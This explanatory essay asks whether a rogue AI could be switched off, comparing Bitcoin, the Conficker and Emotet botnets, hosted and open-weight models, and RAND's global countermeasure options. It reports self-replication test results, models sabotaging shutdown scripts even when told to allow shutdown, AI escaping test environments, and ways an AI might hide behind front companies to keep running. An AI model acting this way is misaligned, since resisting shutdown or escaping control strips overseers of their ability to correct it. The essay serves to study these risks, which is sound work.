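If someone learned to forge Bitcoin's signatures, they could spend other people's coins. Nodes would accept the forged payments as valid, so the network would keep running while the currency became worthless. Developers could write an upgrade, but the lack of central control that makes Bitcoin hard to shut down also means that nobody could order thousands of operators to install it. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reported a warning from the bank Standard Chartered that Bitcoin's decentralised governance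 could slow such an upgrade.

### Conficker and Emotet

Yampolskiy's virus example is weaker if it refers to a virus on a single computer, because the owner can nearly always remove it, by wiping the disk if nothing else works. Removing every copy worldwide is much harder, and the results vary a good deal.

Conficker, a program that spread by itself between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before, but many people had not installed the update. It infected millions of machines. Each one generated a list of web addresses where it might find new instructions, at first 250 a day and later 50,000. A group of companies and researchers worked to register or block those addresses before Conficker's makers could use them. This largely cut the makers off from the infected computers but did not remove the program, and many owners never removed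 it either. Microsoft still found Conficker on 1.7 million machines in the last quarter of 2011.

Emotet, which spread mainly through email attachments, had a more conventional design in which its operators controlled the infected computers through several hundred servers. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over those servers. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers in the ten months before the operation. The police then used Emotet's own update system to send the machines a file that deleted the program on 25 April. The operation did turn Emotet off, but it was back by November because criminals who still had the software built a new network.

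The outcome in these cases depended on how the infected computers were controlled, not on how many there were. Emotet relied on servers that police could seize, which is how authorities normally disable a botnet, a network of infected computers under someone else's control. Conficker's changing list of addresses made such a seizure much harder. Criminals have since used Bitcoin for the same purpose: Raghavan and Schneier describe a botnet that coordinated through Bitcoin's record because the record is available everywhere and hard to take down.

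### Why people keep Bitcoin running

Conficker survived on computers whose owners hadn't noticed it or hadn't bothered to remove it, while Bitcoin survives because people want it. Miners run it for money, and most node operators are volunteers who want to check payments for themselves or believe in the currency. A node needs only an ordinary computer with a large disk, so replacing a lost one is cheap. When China drove miners out, people, not the software, found new sites, signed electricity contracts and shipped the machines.

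People choose to keep Bitcoin running, which weakens the comparison with a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside anyone's control. Few people would knowingly pay the electricity bill for a system that was trying to harm them. Countries that competed to attract Bitcoin miners would also have much more reason to cooperate against a dangerous AI than against a currency.

The obvious reply is that an AI could persuade people to help it or, as shanzson suggested on LessWrong, pay for what it needs. Miners' recent behaviour gives some support to the idea of payment. Several large mining companies have turned to AI data centres because the work pays better, and one, Hut 8, has signed AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation*. These are ordinary deals with known customers, but they show how readily the owners of power and buildings will switch to whoever pays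 more. An AI that hid behind a front company might simply be able to pay these owners, without having to persuade them to help it.

An AI could pay suppliers to keep it running if it had money and a way to hide the source, even without superintelligence. Investigators could trace the payments or warn the suppliers, and a supplier who learned whom they were serving could shut the AI down. Persuasion might be more reliable, since a person who sincerely wanted the AI to survive would ignore the warning. How much that person could help would depend on whether the AI could run on hardware they owned, as a Bitcoin node can.

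## Whether present AI systems can be turned off

Whether people can turn off a current AI system depends mainly on who has its weights. A hosted model runs only on computers that its developer or the developer's cloud providers control. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. In 2026 the US government got two hosted models switched off within hours, but it cannot do the same to an open-weight model.

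### The June 2026 withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it pulled both models for everyone that evening. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect a global kill switch. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

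The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor security flaws that the government already knew about. If Sacks is right, Anthropic kept a valuable model running despite the government's request, as Connor Leahy would have predicted, but stopped when ordered to.

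The episode is good evidence for Yann LeCun's picture of an AI in a data centre with an off switch. Hosted models run on many machines, and Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that Claude and ChatGPT each use several data centres, but one company could still cut off access to all of them. It was an easy test, though, because the models did nothing to prevent the withdrawal and both were new, so few customers can have come to depend on them. Oliver Sourbut expected such dependence to be the first obstacle that mattered. Anthropic also blocked its customers without destroying the weights, so it could restore the models quickly.

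It is less clear whether the government could do this again at will. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible, but noted that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software. The administration has since set up a framework for advanced models but has not published it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* in October.

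### Open-weight models

An order like the one in June would achieve very little against an open-weight model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A government could make the developer and the main download sites remove the file, but everyone who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it.

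Open-weight models are not far behind hosted ones. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about as well on benchmarks as the industry's leaders and was far cheaper to run. A government that switches off a dangerous hosted model therefore can't count on keeping similar abilities from the public for long.

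Open-weight models are the closest present parallel to Bitcoin. Many people in many countries have copies, and nobody controls them all. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and 48 other companies have also formed an alliance to promote open-weight models, according to ACS.

Downloaded AI models are in one respect harder to turn off than Bitcoin. A Bitcoin node that loses contact with the others can't take part in payments, which is why researchers could calculate how much damage would break up the network. A downloaded model works on a computer with no internet connection. However, it does nothing until somebody runs it, and running a large model takes far better hardware than running a Bitcoin node.

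### What a copy needs in order to run

In one online exchange about whether an AI would be as hard to remove as a computer virus, a reader objected that an AI's files are far too big. The reader wrote that a typical virus takes up a few megabytes at most, whereas the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 takes up 400 gigabytes. It would not fit on a typical laptop, and future models could be much larger.

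At 100 megabits a second, a reasonable speed for a home connection, downloading 400 gigabytes (3,200,000 megabits) takes 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. The 400-gigabyte figure matches a compressed version of R1, and the original release is nearer 700 gigabytes.

| What is copied | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 10,000 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus | 5 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | Less than 0.01 seconds |
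| A small AI model | 5 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 4 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, compressed | 400 gigabytes | 9 hours | 5 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1, as released | 700 gigabytes | 16 hours | 9 minutes |

This is a good objection to the virus comparison but a poor one to the Bitcoin comparison, because Bitcoin's full record of payments is more than 600 gigabytes and thousands of volunteers have downloaded it. The main difference between running a Bitcoin node and running an AI model is memory. A node can keep its record on a cheap disk and look things up when it needs them. A model uses its weights to produce every word, so the computer has to hold them in memory it can read very quickly.

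Companies usually do this with specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, a common one, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed R1 would fill five of them and leave no room for the text it was working on. An operator would therefore use a server with eight H100s, which can cost more than $200,000 and draws as much power as several homes. Hobbyists have run R1 from ordinary server memory for much less money, but at only a few words a second. Few of the millions of computers that Conficker infected could have run it at all.

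There are three replies to the objection, and each has a drawback. Smaller models fit on a laptop, but an AI that shrank itself to spread would lose some of the intelligence that made it dangerous. Connections between data centres are often a hundred times faster than a home connection, which cuts the nine hours to about five minutes, but an AI can use them only if it has access to a data centre. It could get that access by renting computers, but their owner could switch them off if they knew what the AI was running.

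The size objection will probably weaken as hardware improves. For now, a capable AI is so large that it could hide on far fewer machines than a virus can, and most of those machines belong to companies that investigators can identify.

### Whether models can copy themselves

People could do all the copying described so far, but Yampolskiy was worried about an AI that makes its own backups. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how close models are to doing this. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the institute divided self-copying into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, starting a copy on another computer, and keeping it running. They wrote 20 groups of tasks covering these parts and tested five models on them.

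The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights that had only simple protection. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

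The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the success rate on its self-copying tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. The tests were simplified and covered separate steps, all of which an AI would need to complete to escape, so its chance of escaping was not 60%. If it had a 60% chance at each of four steps and only one try, it would get through all four about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). An AI that could keep trying without anyone noticing would succeed much more often.

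Models have become much more capable since 2025, so these results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do. The tests also matter differently for hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model would have to get its weights past its developer's security, and the developer can watch for a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes. An open-weight model could skip that step because its weights are already public.

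### Whether models resist being switched off

An AI that can copy itself might still have no inclination to avoid shutdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested for this inclination in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could accept the shutdown and leave the work unfinished, or alter the short program that carried it out.

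In one version of the test, the instructions told the model to allow itself to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, its codex-mini in 12 and its o4-mini in 1. The Claude and Gemini models always complied. Without that instruction, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), gave a more ordinary explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When the researchers added an instruction that allowing the shutdown came first, even if it left problems unsolved, the models they tested stopped resisting.

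This explains much of the behaviour, but perhaps not all of it. In a longer paper that September, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade reported that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to interfere with it. The rate reached 97% in some versions of the test. It depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and models were more likely to resist when the prompt suggested that their survival was at stake.

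A model that disables a shutdown program to finish its maths obstructs the people trying to turn it off, whether or not it cares about surviving. It behaves like Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot and lacks the deference that the off-switch game was meant to produce. But the experiments tested only whether a model would tamper with a switch within its reach. The researchers could have stopped any of these models from outside by closing the program or cutting the power. Developers should therefore keep the switch where the model cannot edit it, which is easy on their own computers but impossible on computers they do not control.

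### Stopping an AI that has already spread

*Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 AI models had escaped from test environments and breached several organisations. A rogue AI with copies all over the world would be harder to turn off. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined three ways the United States could respond to one alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI threatened humanity and could survive without people to maintain its machines, and he found none of the three responses reliable.

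The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires and electronics. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre piece of metal, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. Only a real pulse would show how much equipment would survive.

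One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimated that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. They would have to be spaced out to give the atmosphere time to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulses would also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI.

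Shutting down the internet would do less direct damage, but Vermeer doubted that anyone could do it completely. He looked at three ways to try:

| Target | What the United States would need | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system that directs traffic between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, most of them probably foreign | A capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks |
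| The system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States | Many computers keep copies of the addresses for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly |
| Cables and the buildings where networks connect | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Traffic could move to private cables, satellites and connections within countries |

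Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest connection points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. That could slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. But it would not remove any of the copies, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet. Hospitals, banks and utilities would be in trouble long before that work was finished.

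Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. Another, a hunter-killer AI, would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. He thinks this is the most promising approach, partly because people could give a hunter-killer AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But neither kind exists, and a program strong enough to win might be hard to control. An off switch would help people stop it afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

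Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because he was looking for options with worldwide reach. He accepts that local measures would be better than a nuclear pulse if people knew where the targets were. Present models need expensive hardware, so a similar AI might have only a limited number of places to run. His conclusion is therefore less bleak than it first appears, since his pessimism applies to an AI that could run almost anywhere and repair its own machines, which no present system can do.

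### Knowing what to switch off

Local measures depend on people recognising what has happened. RAND tested this part of the problem in 2025 with a simulated crisis in which groups of 10 to 16 people played senior US officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs with different participants, many of them current or former officials. Each run began after a huge cyberattack of unknown origin had hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles.

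The players' responses depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks. They could not prepare for a confrontation with China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and had since spread around the world.

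The scenario's designers chose that week-long delay, so it is not evidence of how long a real investigation would take. The players' comments on their options are more informative. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down the affected systems but judged the government's ability to do so as poor. They did not know which equipment was most at risk or how to reach the companies that ran it, some of which were abroad. According to RAND, the players did find some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

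An earlier RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, points to the same weakness. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that companies' safety plans set no clear threshold for declaring an emergency, and warned that containment might fail if an AI had gained control of enough resources before anyone detected it. Both problems could arise with an AI that is not superintelligent.

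### Keeping models off the internet

Vermeer concluded that preventing such a crisis matters more than planning to end one. As a preventive measure, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues called in October 2026 for companies to deny internet access by default to models capable of hacking (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). According to a Ukrainian news report, ВолиньPost's *«Хрещені батьки ШІ» і 406 науковців закликали негайно відключити штучний інтелект*, the signatories came from 34 countries and also wanted independent supervision and an international body to set standards, because they considered companies' voluntary promises inadequate.

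According to the Ukrainian headline, the scientists demand that all artificial intelligence go offline at once, but the proposal Kervin describes is much narrower. Even that proposal would sacrifice a lot, since many of the most useful things AI models do, such as searching the web and running errands online, need a connection. However, an AI without a connection would have to get past its isolation before it could copy itself anywhere, and its developer could still turn it off. The rule would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because each owner decides whether to connect their own copy.
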